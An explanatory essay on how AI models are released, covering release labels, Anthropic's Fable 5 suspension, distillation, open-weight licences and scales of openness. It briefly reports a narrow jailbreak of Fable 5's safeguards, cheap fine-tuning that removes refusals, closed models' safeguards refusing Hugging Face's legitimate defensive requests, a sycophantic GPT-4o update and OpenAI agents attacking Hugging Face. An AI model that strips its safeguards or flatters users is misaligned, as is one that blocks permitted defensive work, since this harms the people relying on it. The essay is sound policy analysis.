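Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI, for example, published the safety report on its research tool Deep Research weeks after releasing it, and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". The developer again chose the label, but OpenAI could point to stronger models it already offered, whereas Google had presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet.

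### Whether the label or the reach should decide

The lawmakers' definition would tie the duty to publish to the public's actual access to a model. If the duty depended on the developer's label instead, the developer could choose when it began. Google could have kept calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" until December 2025 and owed the public no report until then, although anyone could have used the model. Outsiders can check when a model becomes publicly accessible, which is also when members of the public can first misuse it or be harmed by it.

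There are some reasons to accept an "experimental" label. Early users find faults during trials, and a developer may run fewer trials if it must write a full report before each one. The label also warns businesses not to rely on the model. Reach can be hard to judge too, for instance when a company tests a model on a small share of a very large user base.

None of these difficulties applied to a free release open to everyone. The deadline for publishing basic safety information should depend on how widely a model is available, while the deadline for the full technical report can reasonably depend on the release's label. Google could have published its six-page card on 25 March, since by its own account it had finished its pre-release testing, and the detailed report in June.

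### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Project Glasswing partners who already had Mythos Preview. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. According to a footnote in Anthropic's launch post, the safeguards "are what distinguish the two models" and are the reason for the different names.

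Fable 5's extra safeguards are mostly classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of misuse. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. When a classifier detects such a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers strict, so they also catch harmless requests, including most questions about biology and chemistry. In early data, they flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, users got practically the same performance as Mythos 5 users.

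Anthropic removed the cybersecurity safeguards for its Glasswing partners. It also planned a separate programme to give selected biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic's developer guide describes Mythos 5 more loosely, as the same model "without the safety classifiers". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) likewise reported that Anthropic would lift "some safeguards". Anyone assessing the release would need to know which safeguards each partner's version has.

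Before launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of pre-launch testing. Anthropic conceded that such methods are probably impossible to rule out. It wanted to make them slow and expensive enough for it to notice an attacker in time, and began keeping all customers' traffic for 30 days to help with this.

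### The suspension of June 2026

The public release lasted three days before the US government intervened.

| Date in 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Opens to the public | Opens to Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables it for all customers | Anthropic disables it for all customers |
| 26 June | Still offline | The government lets selected US organisations have it back |
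| 30 June | The government lifts its export controls | The government lifts its export controls |
| 1 July | Returns on Anthropic's own services | Back for the selected organisations, with talks continuing over other partners |

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that Lutnick's department sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order relied on export control powers, which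 the government was not previously known to have used in this way, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

American users also lost access, although the order did not mention them. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality on the spot (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). Its other models kept running. Kahn (2026) had reported the shutdown in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* by 12:25 am, about seven hours after the letter arrived.

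The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass like this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that such a standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

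Anthropic's comparison is a good argument that this bypass gave attackers little they did not already have, but it is weaker evidence about what else attackers might have got out of Fable 5. Researchers had found the bypass soon after launch, and on 12 June officials could not be sure that it worked only for simple flaws. The officials could still have explained their concern. Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence of the bypass.

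Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, reported that Fable 5 stayed offline when Lutnick cleared Mythos 5's return. The news article *Fable's return and fallout* reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited "significant progress" in the negotiations. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model. Anthropic had vetted the Mythos 5 partners and could restore access to some of them without admitting anyone else, but it knew much less about Fable 5's public users.

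Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests in everyday programming more often. The government then lifted the controls, as Moon (2026) confirmed in *US Government Allows Anthropic To Redeploy Its Mythos And Fable AI Models*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, but only on Anthropic's own services at first. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

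Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs and how easily others could learn the method. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. If a shared scale had existed in June, the company and the government might have been able to argue about something more specific, although they could still have disagreed about the scores.

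### What a developer can and cannot take back

Anthropic had not published the weights, so it could withdraw the model from every customer in an evening and bring it back with a stronger filter.

An operator can target this control only as precisely as it can identify its users. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it cut off both. A hosted model may also become unavailable without warning, even after the developer has declared it generally available. A company that had moved its software to Fable 5 in the first three days would have had to switch to another model on a Friday night.

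Withdrawal also doesn't remove answers that users already have, such as a list of flaws in a bank's software. The records Anthropic keeps for 30 days could help it find out what a suspicious customer had asked and perhaps warn the bank.

### Copying a model through its answers

People can also use a hosted model's answers to train another model, a kind of copying called distillation. The copier writes a large set of questions, sends them to the hosted model through its API, and trains its own model to give similar replies. The copier never sees the original weights, and the copy usually falls short of the original, but it can gain useful skills at a small fraction of the original cost.

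If each question is 500 tokens long and each reply, including the model's reasoning, is 1,000 tokens, then at Fable 5's prices a question costs half a cent and a reply five cents. A million pairs would cost about $55,000, compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model. The copier also has to pay for training and needs a capable model of its own to start from.

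What the API returns affects how much someone trying to copy a model can learn. Output probabilities show how likely the model was to choose other words at each step, and a raw chain of thought shows how it reached its answer. Anthropic withholds Fable 5's chain of thought, which makes the model harder to copy, whatever the reason for withholding it. Copying is hard to detect because any one question may look like ordinary use, and the copier can spread questions over many accounts.

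Anthropic reported in June 2026 that it had found large-scale attempts to distil Claude's abilities into competing models "in authoritarian countries". It warned that others could release the resulting models without suitable safeguards. Fable 5 has a classifier that looks for such attempts and passes suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so the copiers it catches learn from a weaker model. In the launch post, Anthropic did not name any companies or say how much the copiers obtained. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from learning from its products.

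On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a more specific accusation, that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built its model Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5. The Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that experts doubted the accusation. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, said that Fable 5 had not been public long enough for anyone to collect the data, train a model and release it. Fable 5 had been available for three days in June and three weeks in July. The timing makes it unlikely that Moonshot built the whole model this way, but does not rule out a late round of training on Fable 5's answers.

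Kimi K3, which ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis' index, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. If Kratsios was right, it has some of Fable 5's abilities, and neither Anthropic's classifiers nor another shutdown would affect it.

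## Identifying releases of model weights: gated, open-weight and open-source

How a weight release is classified depends on whether anyone can download the file or only people the developer has approved, what the licence allows, and whether the developer has also published the training data and code.

| Form | Who can download the weights | What the licence allows | Training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
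| Gated weights | Approved applicants | Often research only | Usually unpublished |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | Anyone | Many uses, with limits on some users or products | Usually unpublished |
| Open weights, permissive licence | Anyone | Almost any use, including commercial | Usually unpublished |
| Open source, as the Open Source Initiative defines it | Anyone | Any use | Full code, and at least a detailed description of the data |

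### Gated weights and the LLaMA leak

In a gated release, people apply for the weights, usually by saying who they are and what they want the model for, and the developer gives the weights only to applicants it approves. The developer knows who has a copy but can't see what they do with it.

A release can have a form on its download page without being gated. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, a developer can have the site approve every applicant automatically, so anyone who fills in the form gets the file. A better test is whether the developer ever turns people away. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer excludes some users, for example by age.

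Meta tried a gated release with its language model LLaMA in February 2023. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Meta gave researchers access to the weights case by case, but the weights leaked a week later and have been publicly available since. The paper notes that model weights usually took up less than 256 gigabytes, so people could share them easily and without leaving a trace.

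Every approved researcher had a complete copy, so one careless or disloyal recipient could end the restriction by leaking it. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.5%, that chance is about 10% for 20 recipients and more than 99% for 1,000. A developer can therefore keep weights gated among a few partners, but probably not among thousands of researchers.

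The leak made LLaMA an open-weight model without Meta's consent. Meta's terms still limited it to research, so a company that built a product on a leaked copy risked a lawsuit, but the terms were unlikely to deter criminals. Anyone describing the release should give both the form Meta chose and the form LLaMA had a week later, and should base any estimate of risk on the later form.

### What the licence allows

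Permissive software licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT let anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the required notices. Restrictive licences add conditions. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces a model that anyone can download under "limited commercial terms". *Reflection's beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) describes two of these terms. Products built on the model must display "Built with Muse Spark Open", and a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to the model as a service.

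These conditions protect Meta's business but do little to prevent misuse. Other licences forbid harmful uses, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that these terms are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. Whether a licence is restrictive or permissive therefore matters much more to a company building a product than to someone estimating the risk of an attack.

The name of a licence can mislead. The analyst firm RedMonk, in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, says that K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was not open source, although its licence had "MIT" in its name. Moonshot then chose stricter terms for K3. Alibaba released a version of Qwen 3.8-Max with 27 billion parameters (in practice, weights) under Apache 2.0, but put commercial restrictions on the version with 2.4 trillion. Anyone checking a licence therefore has to read the one for the exact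 version and size in use.

Developers may also be unable to enforce these licences. The licences rely on copyright, and RedMonk notes that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights. If it does not, a developer might still hold people to a contract they accepted when they downloaded the file, but someone who got a copy from a friend may never have accepted one.

### Open source in the strict sense

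The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, change and share the system for any purpose. The developer must provide the weights, the full code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer can withhold data that it cannot legally share, such as medical records.

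Some researchers need the training data itself. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of tracing how biases in the data reach the model, which requires comparing the two. Researchers also need to know whether the data included questions from a public test, because a model trained on the answers will score higher than it should.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls most leading downloadable models "open-weight" rather than "open source" because their developers withhold the datasets and the training process. According to the newsletter *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*, Nvidia came closer to the OSI's definition with Nemotron 3 Super by publishing training datasets and recipes along with the weights. The model's licence would also have to qualify. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation asked the OSI to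 approve OpenMDW-1.1, a licence written for AI models, which already covers 19 of Nvidia's. RedMonk thought the application might fail because of disputes over the licence's definitions.

The label can have legal consequences, since the EU's AI Act exempts some open models from certain duties. The label matters less for misuse, because misusing a finished model mainly requires the weights. The data and code are most useful to people who want to study the model or train a similar one.

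### Five properties of open weights

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. Each has benefits but also removes a safeguard that a hosted release can have.

With broader access, the developer can no longer vet users or close their accounts, but universities and small companies can build on the model without asking permission, and more outsiders can look for its faults. Using the model still takes expertise and computing power, so even when it is available to everyone, far fewer people can use it.

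Customisation lets users train away a model's refusals. According to the framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, one person can do this and pass the altered model on to many others. Users can also weaken refusals by accident, by fine-tuning a model on harmless data. Developers can make tampering harder, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) expects such defences to withstand only limited tampering. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss for resistance to tampering before release.

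Customisation lets users decide what a model should refuse, which can help both defenders and attackers. Hugging Face needed this freedom in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked it. RedMonk reports that Hugging Face first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests for help with the defence, so it used Z.ai's open-weight model GLM instead.

Running a model locally removes the safeguards around it, including any software that marks text or images as made by AI. Tse and colleagues worry that without such marks, deepfakes and phishing messages will be harder to detect. But local users keep their data private and can work without an internet connection.

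A developer also cannot withdraw open weights, and the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that developers cannot make sure every copy receives a safety update. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that warning signs in tests should trigger action sooner when a developer plans to publish the weights.

This permanence can benefit users. Companies regularly retire hosted models, and Kapoor and colleagues say that this has made it harder for scientists to repeat one another's experiments. Anthropic's customers lost Claude Fable 5 overnight in June 2026, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

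Finally, the developer cannot monitor use, so it cannot spot patterns of abuse or trace an attack to an account. How much anyone else can see depends on where the model runs. If it runs on a user's own computer, no outside company monitors it. A general cloud provider may not know which models are running on the machines it rents out. A company that specialises in hosting models does know, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with such companies on monitoring. In return, users gain privacy, and researchers can do legitimate work that filters would block, such as simulating how people abuse one another online.

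### Reflection AI's Beam

Reflection AI, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, unveiled its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026. News reports called it an open-weight model, but the public could not download it yet. Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, reported that selected users could try an early version through a waitlist while Reflection finished its tests. These included red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Beam remained a preview for 11 days, during which Reflection could still have cancelled the release of the weights.

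Reflection AI published Beam's weights on 16 October under Apache 2.0, according to EconoTimes' *Reflection AI Makes Beam Weights Available for Download to Developers* (2026). *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the release included code templates for fine-tuning and tools that measure how a change affects the model's abilities and safeguards. A careful company can use these tools to check that fine-tuning has not weakened Beam's refusals, but nobody has to use them.

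Anyone can download Beam, and its licence is permissive. But the materials Deutscher lists do not include the original training data or a description of it. Unless Reflection provides those too, Beam is an open-weight model and does not meet the OSI's definition of open source, despite the article's headline.

The wait between announcement and download was short for an American model. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically publish weights within 10 to 14 days, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they publish them at all. RedMonk thinks developers used to delay mostly for safety reviews but now delay more often for commercial reasons. A delay is therefore weak evidence of careful testing unless the developer says what it tested.

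### Who can run Beam

A computer has to hold Beam's 501 billion parameters in memory to run it at a useful speed. The memory needed depends on how many bits, the zeros and ones of computer storage, each parameter takes up. There are eight bits in a byte, so

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Reflection offers Beam in three formats, which EconoTimes lists as BF16, FP8 and NVFP4.

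| Format | Bits per parameter | Calculation | Memory for the weights | Example of hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 501 × 16 ÷ 8 | About 1,000 GB | Two servers, each with eight 80 GB chips |
| FP8 | 8 | 501 × 8 ÷ 8 | About 500 GB | One such server |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 501 × 4 ÷ 8 | About 250 GB | One desktop computer with 512 GB |

The smaller formats use quantisation, which rounds each parameter more coarsely and makes the answers somewhat worse. The figures are minimums because a 4-bit file also contains scaling factors that make it slightly larger, and the computer needs more memory for the conversation it is processing.

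An ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory cannot hold Beam in any of these formats. Apple's Mac Studio, an expensive desktop that Meta says comes with up to 512 GB, could hold the smallest, the 4-bit version. Meta also says that two Mac Studios can run Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. At 16 bits that model would need about 1,630 GB, more than the two machines have together, so the version they run must be quantised.

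Speed depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 23 billion of its parameters to produce each token. The rest have to stay in memory because the next token may use them. At 4 bits per parameter, the computer has to read about 12 GB for every token. Meta gives the Mac Studio's memory speed as 1.2 terabytes a second, which would allow at most about 100 tokens a second. That is fast enough for one person, though real speeds would be lower. A company with thousands of customers would need data-centre hardware.

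Some open models are too large to run locally, even with compressed weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits each, and RedMonk considers it impractical to run locally.

### How a download becomes an API

People without suitable hardware can use an open-weight model through a hosting company, which downloads the weights and runs the model on its own servers. Customers open an account and pay by the token, as they would with a closed model.

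Marshall found four companies offering Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, for $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Reflection runs its own service for Beam, which is free during a public test. Partners such as Baseten also offer Beam and set their own prices.

A hosting company can filter requests, keep records and ban customers, so people who use Beam through one may face many of the safeguards of a hosted release. But each company chooses its own safeguards, and a customer banned by one can go to another or download the weights. Reflection also cannot make these companies stop offering Beam, because Apache 2.0 allows them to continue.

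A model offered through an API may be open-weight or closed, even when a company other than its developer runs the API. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, offer Anthropic's closed models under agreements with Anthropic. Readers can tell how a model has been released by looking for a public copy of the weights and reading its licence.

### How far open models trail closed ones

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took each leading open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index of general ability and looked up when a public closed model had first reached that score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days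 behind.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and another 29 days had passed by the time of the measurement. The figure does not predict when open models will catch up with today's leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. Raschka counted only closed models that were available to the public, so the lag behind models that developers keep private or share with chosen partners may be longer.

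Other measurements from 2026 show similar or somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research institute, used its own index to estimate an average lag of four months in the first part of the year. For hacking skills, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate of four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills.

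The measured lag of open models depends on the test used. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. One possible reason is that developers of open models train more on public test questions or similar material. If so, an index that relies on public questions would understate the gap.

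The lag between closed and open models roughly indicates how long a closed model's safeguards can keep an ability out of general reach. If open models stay six or seven months behind in hacking, an attack that only closed models can carry out in December 2026 will be possible with a downloaded model by about the middle of 2027. Software companies have until then to fix the flaws it exploits.

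## Placing a release on a spectrum

People often need to compare forms of release, for instance to decide which of two models needs more testing. Researchers have published several scales for this purpose. Most run from closed to open, but they measure different things, so a model's position can vary between scales.

### Two scales from closed to open

Solaiman drew up a six-level scale in 2023, based on publicly known systems from the previous five years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, lists seven options in a table. The two match roughly as follows, with examples from one source or the other.

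| Solaiman's level | Closest option in the Safety Report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Fully closed | Google's Flamingo |
| Gradual or staged release | None | GPT-2 |
| Hosted access | Hosted access, through one application | Midjourney, an image generator |
| Cloud-based or API access | API access to the model | Claude 4 |
| Cloud-based or API access | API access to fine-tuning | GPT-5 |
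| Downloadable | Weights for download | Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Fully open | Weights, data and code, with limits on use | BLOOM |
| Fully open | Weights, data and code, without limits on use | GPT-J |

Solaiman's scale mainly measures how much of a system outsiders can access. They can study and audit a more open system more thoroughly, but its developer has less power to control the risks.

The second level, staged release, doesn't quite fit because it describes the timing of a release rather than the kind of access. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it studied possible harms. Solaiman classifies each system by how it was first released, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone can now download it. Bengio and colleagues leave staging out of their table and treat it as a precaution a developer can take before releasing a model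 widely.

The Safety Report's table also classifies releases by what users can change and what the licence allows. BLOOM, a language model built by more than 1,000 researchers, is fully open on Solaiman's scale because the public can get all its components. The Safety Report puts it one step lower because its licence restricts some uses.

Solaiman treats gating, the decision to admit only selected users, as a separate choice from the level of access. A developer can gate hosted, API or downloadable access, or open any of them to the public, but cannot gate a fully open system. The level alone is a poor guide to how many people can use a model. GPT-5.6 Sol was at the API level when about 20 approved partners had it, and it stayed at that level when OpenAI opened it to the public two weeks later.

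### Crossing release with capability

Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* helps developers decide which precautions to take, rather than ranking models or releases by openness. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. The developer picks one of three capability classes and one of four release types, and gets advice for that combination.

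The lowest capability class covers specialised models, such as music generators. The middle class includes chatbots and image generators, and the top class is for "frontier" models that go well beyond the current state of the art. The types of release are open access, restricted API and hosted access, closed development, and research release. A developer that plans to widen access in steps should choose its current stage and return to the guidance when it reaches the next one.

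Partnership on AI's advice for the same form of release varies widely with the model. The developer of an openly released music model might only need to monitor public feedback after launch. For a frontier model behind an API, the checklist is much longer and includes outside testing, incident reports and rules for suspending or retiring the model. Partnership on AI offers no checklist for frontier models with open weights. It advises their developers to start with restricted access and staged rollouts, and to consider open weights once they have shown that their safeguards are adequate.

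Classifying releases by both their form and the model's capability makes sense because the danger of a release depends on what the model can do. But the definition of "frontier" is hard to apply. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, about two months after a public closed model had reached the same score. The guidance doesn't say how large an advance a model has to make to count as frontier, so Moonshot could argue that the advice on frontier models did not apply. Another criterion could put many ordinary programming assistants in the top class, because a model may belong there if its provider lets it take actions in the real world, as many of these assistants now do.

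### Whether developers disclose the stages

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they tell the public. One indicator, "release stages", covers whether a developer discloses the stages of its model's release. The scoring notes list A/B testing, release in a user-facing product, general availability and open-weight release as example stages. They also state that release "falls along a spectrum, with many forms of partial release", and that developers may think about it differently.

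A developer earns the point by clearly identifying the stages its model went through. In the notes' invented example of a qualifying answer, a company tested its model internally for two weeks, then with selected business partners for a month. It then opened a public preview with a waiting list, and declared general availability once the model met its safety thresholds.

OpenAI earned the point for o3, its flagship model in the spring of 2025. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* reproduces the company's answer, which described a preview for early testers, then a launch to ChatGPT Pro and Team subscribers, with API access at the same time or soon after. Business, education and Plus customers came next, followed by users of the free version.

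The evidence for this answer is weak. All three quoted passages are about related models, o3-pro and o3-mini, and none gives the stages for o3 itself. One contradicts the sequence, because Team, Pro, Plus and free users could all start using o3-mini on the same day.

Seven of the 13 developers earned the point. Google earned it by stating that it "may start with testing internally", then move on to trusted testers and a small share of users. This describes Google's usual practice but doesn't specify which of these steps Gemini 2.5 went through. The indicator shows whether a developer has made a clear statement about stages. It doesn't require dates or numbers of users, which a reader would also need to work out who could use a model on a given day.

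Wan and colleagues reduce the spectrum to two labels in their overview of the 13 flagship models, with eight models under "API" and five under "Open weights". They put Midjourney V7 under "API", although Bengio and colleagues use it as their example of access through a single application.

### The case for a spectrum

People who argue for a spectrum object that "open" and "closed" each cover too wide a range of releases. According to the Safety Report, people often call the first four of its seven release options "closed". These range from Flamingo, which outsiders could not use at all, to GPT-5, which customers could fine-tune, so a rule for "closed" models would treat the two alike.

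The middle of the scale also contains useful compromises, which are easy to overlook if the only choices are "open" and "closed". Solaiman describes a tension between keeping powerful systems in the hands of a few large companies and giving everyone, including criminals, the means to misuse them. An API can ease this tension somewhat, because outside researchers can study the model while the developer monitors their use.

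Some dangers associated with open weights also arise in more restricted releases. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's trained protections through its fine-tuning API. A policy that covered only published weights would have missed this risk.

### The case for a line at the weights

The best argument for drawing a sharp line at open weights is that a developer cannot undo their publication. With a more limited release, it can still withdraw or repair the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Because publishing weights too early is a permanent mistake and waiting too long usually only delays the release, the developer should demand much stronger evidence of safety at this step than at any other.

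Removing safeguards also becomes much easier once the weights are public. The MAIAM proposal cites one team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing power, and another that did something similar with only about 100 training examples. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so publishing one model's weights could make other models less safe.

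One reply is that the line should be drawn where weights leave the developer's own security, which would also cover gated releases. A developer loses control when the first outsider receives a copy, and this can happen well before publication, as the LLaMA leak showed.

Others reply that the line matters only for models that can do serious harm. Publishing a music generator is just as irreversible as publishing a model skilled at hacking, but few people would want the same precautions for both. In 2024 a US government agency, the NTIA, found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and to act as they improved. The finding supports looking at what each model can do before deciding how much the line matters. But it was based on the models of 2024, and models have become much better at hacking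 since then, so it gives little reassurance about the strongest models of 2026.

Hosted releases can also do permanent harm. OpenAI could not take back the advice people had already received from its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

These replies narrow the argument but do not refute it. Releasing the weights is still the one step a developer can never reverse, and a good scale should mark it clearly. But a single dividing line hides the steps on either side, which also matter.

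### Should "open source" be a yes-or-no label?

A similar dispute concerns the term "open source". *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sorts earlier work on openness into gradients, scores and yes-or-no definitions such as the Open Source Initiative's.

Supporters of a firm definition give practical reasons. The head of EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models in full, argues that standard open-source licences make it clear what users may legally do and help people combine code from different projects. On this view, custom licences harm everyone who builds on shared work. LLM360, another project that publishes everything, objects to partial releases because they leave other teams to rediscover the missing details. A yes-or-no definition is also harder to exploit than a sliding scale, which lets a company that publishes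 only weights advertise its model as "largely open".

Such a definition is weak because it puts nearly every model in the same category. Of the five developers in the 2025 Index whose flagship models had open weights, only IBM had released code that let others both train and run its model. The Open Source Initiative requires this code, so the other four models fail its definition, as does every API-only model. Llama 4, which anyone can download, therefore falls into the same category as Flamingo, which nobody outside Google could use.

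Different users also need different parts of a release. Basdevant and colleagues list 15 possible benefits of openness and favour describing it along several dimensions. They also discuss a compromise, the Model Openness Framework, which sorts models into three classes based on 15 components. Each class has pass-or-fail requirements, but a model that misses the top class can still qualify for a lower one.

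A firm definition is useful to a company that wants to know whether it may use, change and rebuild a system without asking permission, but it is much less useful for estimating the risk of misuse.

### Available but out of reach

These approaches all describe what a developer has made available. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out that people may still be unable to use it. They divide access into resourcing (the money and hardware a user needs), technical usability (how easy the system is to operate) and utility (whether it does what the user needs, such as working in the right language).

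Cost estimates from early 2025 show how expensive it can be to run a model that is free to download. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed about 12 Nvidia H100 chips to run at full precision on very long texts. At roughly $25,000 each, these cost $300,000, before servers and electricity. A lower-precision version needed at least eight of the chips, or $200,000. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 needed eight H200 chips, which cost $256,000.

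Few people would spend that much when they could pay by the token.

| Model | Weights | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | $5 | $16 |
| DeepSeek v3 | Open | $0.27 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4 | Closed | $10 | $30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | $3 | $15 |

The $300,000 would have bought nearly 19 billion output tokens from Llama through an API. For someone without their own hardware, the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly cheaper than the open Llama, and DeepSeek was by far the cheapest of the four.

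Technical ease can matter even more than price. In a talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked who in the audience had used a language model through a text box and who had run one on their own machine. Far fewer had run one themselves. Solaiman also mentioned that the man who blew up a Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. ChatGPT is a closed system, but using it takes no technical skill beyond typing.

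A model's usefulness varies by user. Swahili was not among the eight languages Meta listed for Llama 3.1, but DeepSeek and OpenAI listed it for their models. A Swahili speaker may therefore have found the closed GPT-4 more accessible than the open Llama.

Each of these barriers keeps out both legitimate users and attackers. Many university laboratories and many criminals cannot afford an expensive model. Supporting a new language opens the model to people who could not use it before, but the developer may have few staff who can recognise misuse in that language.

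Accessibility can also change after a release, even if the developer does nothing. A hosting company may offer the model through a cheap API, or a volunteer may publish a compressed version that fits on a smaller computer. Many more people may then start using the model, though its place on Solaiman's 2023 scale stays the same.

### A release profile

A release profile describes where a release stood on seven separate axes on a stated date, rather than giving it a single position.

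| Axis | Least open | Most open |
|---|---|---|
| What does the developer hand over? | Answers only | Weights, code and training data |
| Who may use the model? | A few people the developer picks | Anyone |
| How many people do use it? | A handful | Hundreds of millions |
| For how long? | A few days | Without end |
| What can users change? | Only their own requests | Everything, including the safeguards |
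| What does the developer see? | Every request and answer | Nothing |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes, at once | No |

One release is more open than another only if it is at least as open on every axis and more open on at least one. Suppose that higher numbers mean more open, and that releases A and B have the values a₁ to a₇ and b₁ to b₇. Then

A is more open than B if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every axis i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one.

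If release A is more open than release B on one axis but less open on another, neither is more open overall. Releases therefore form a partial order, in which only some pairs can be ranked.

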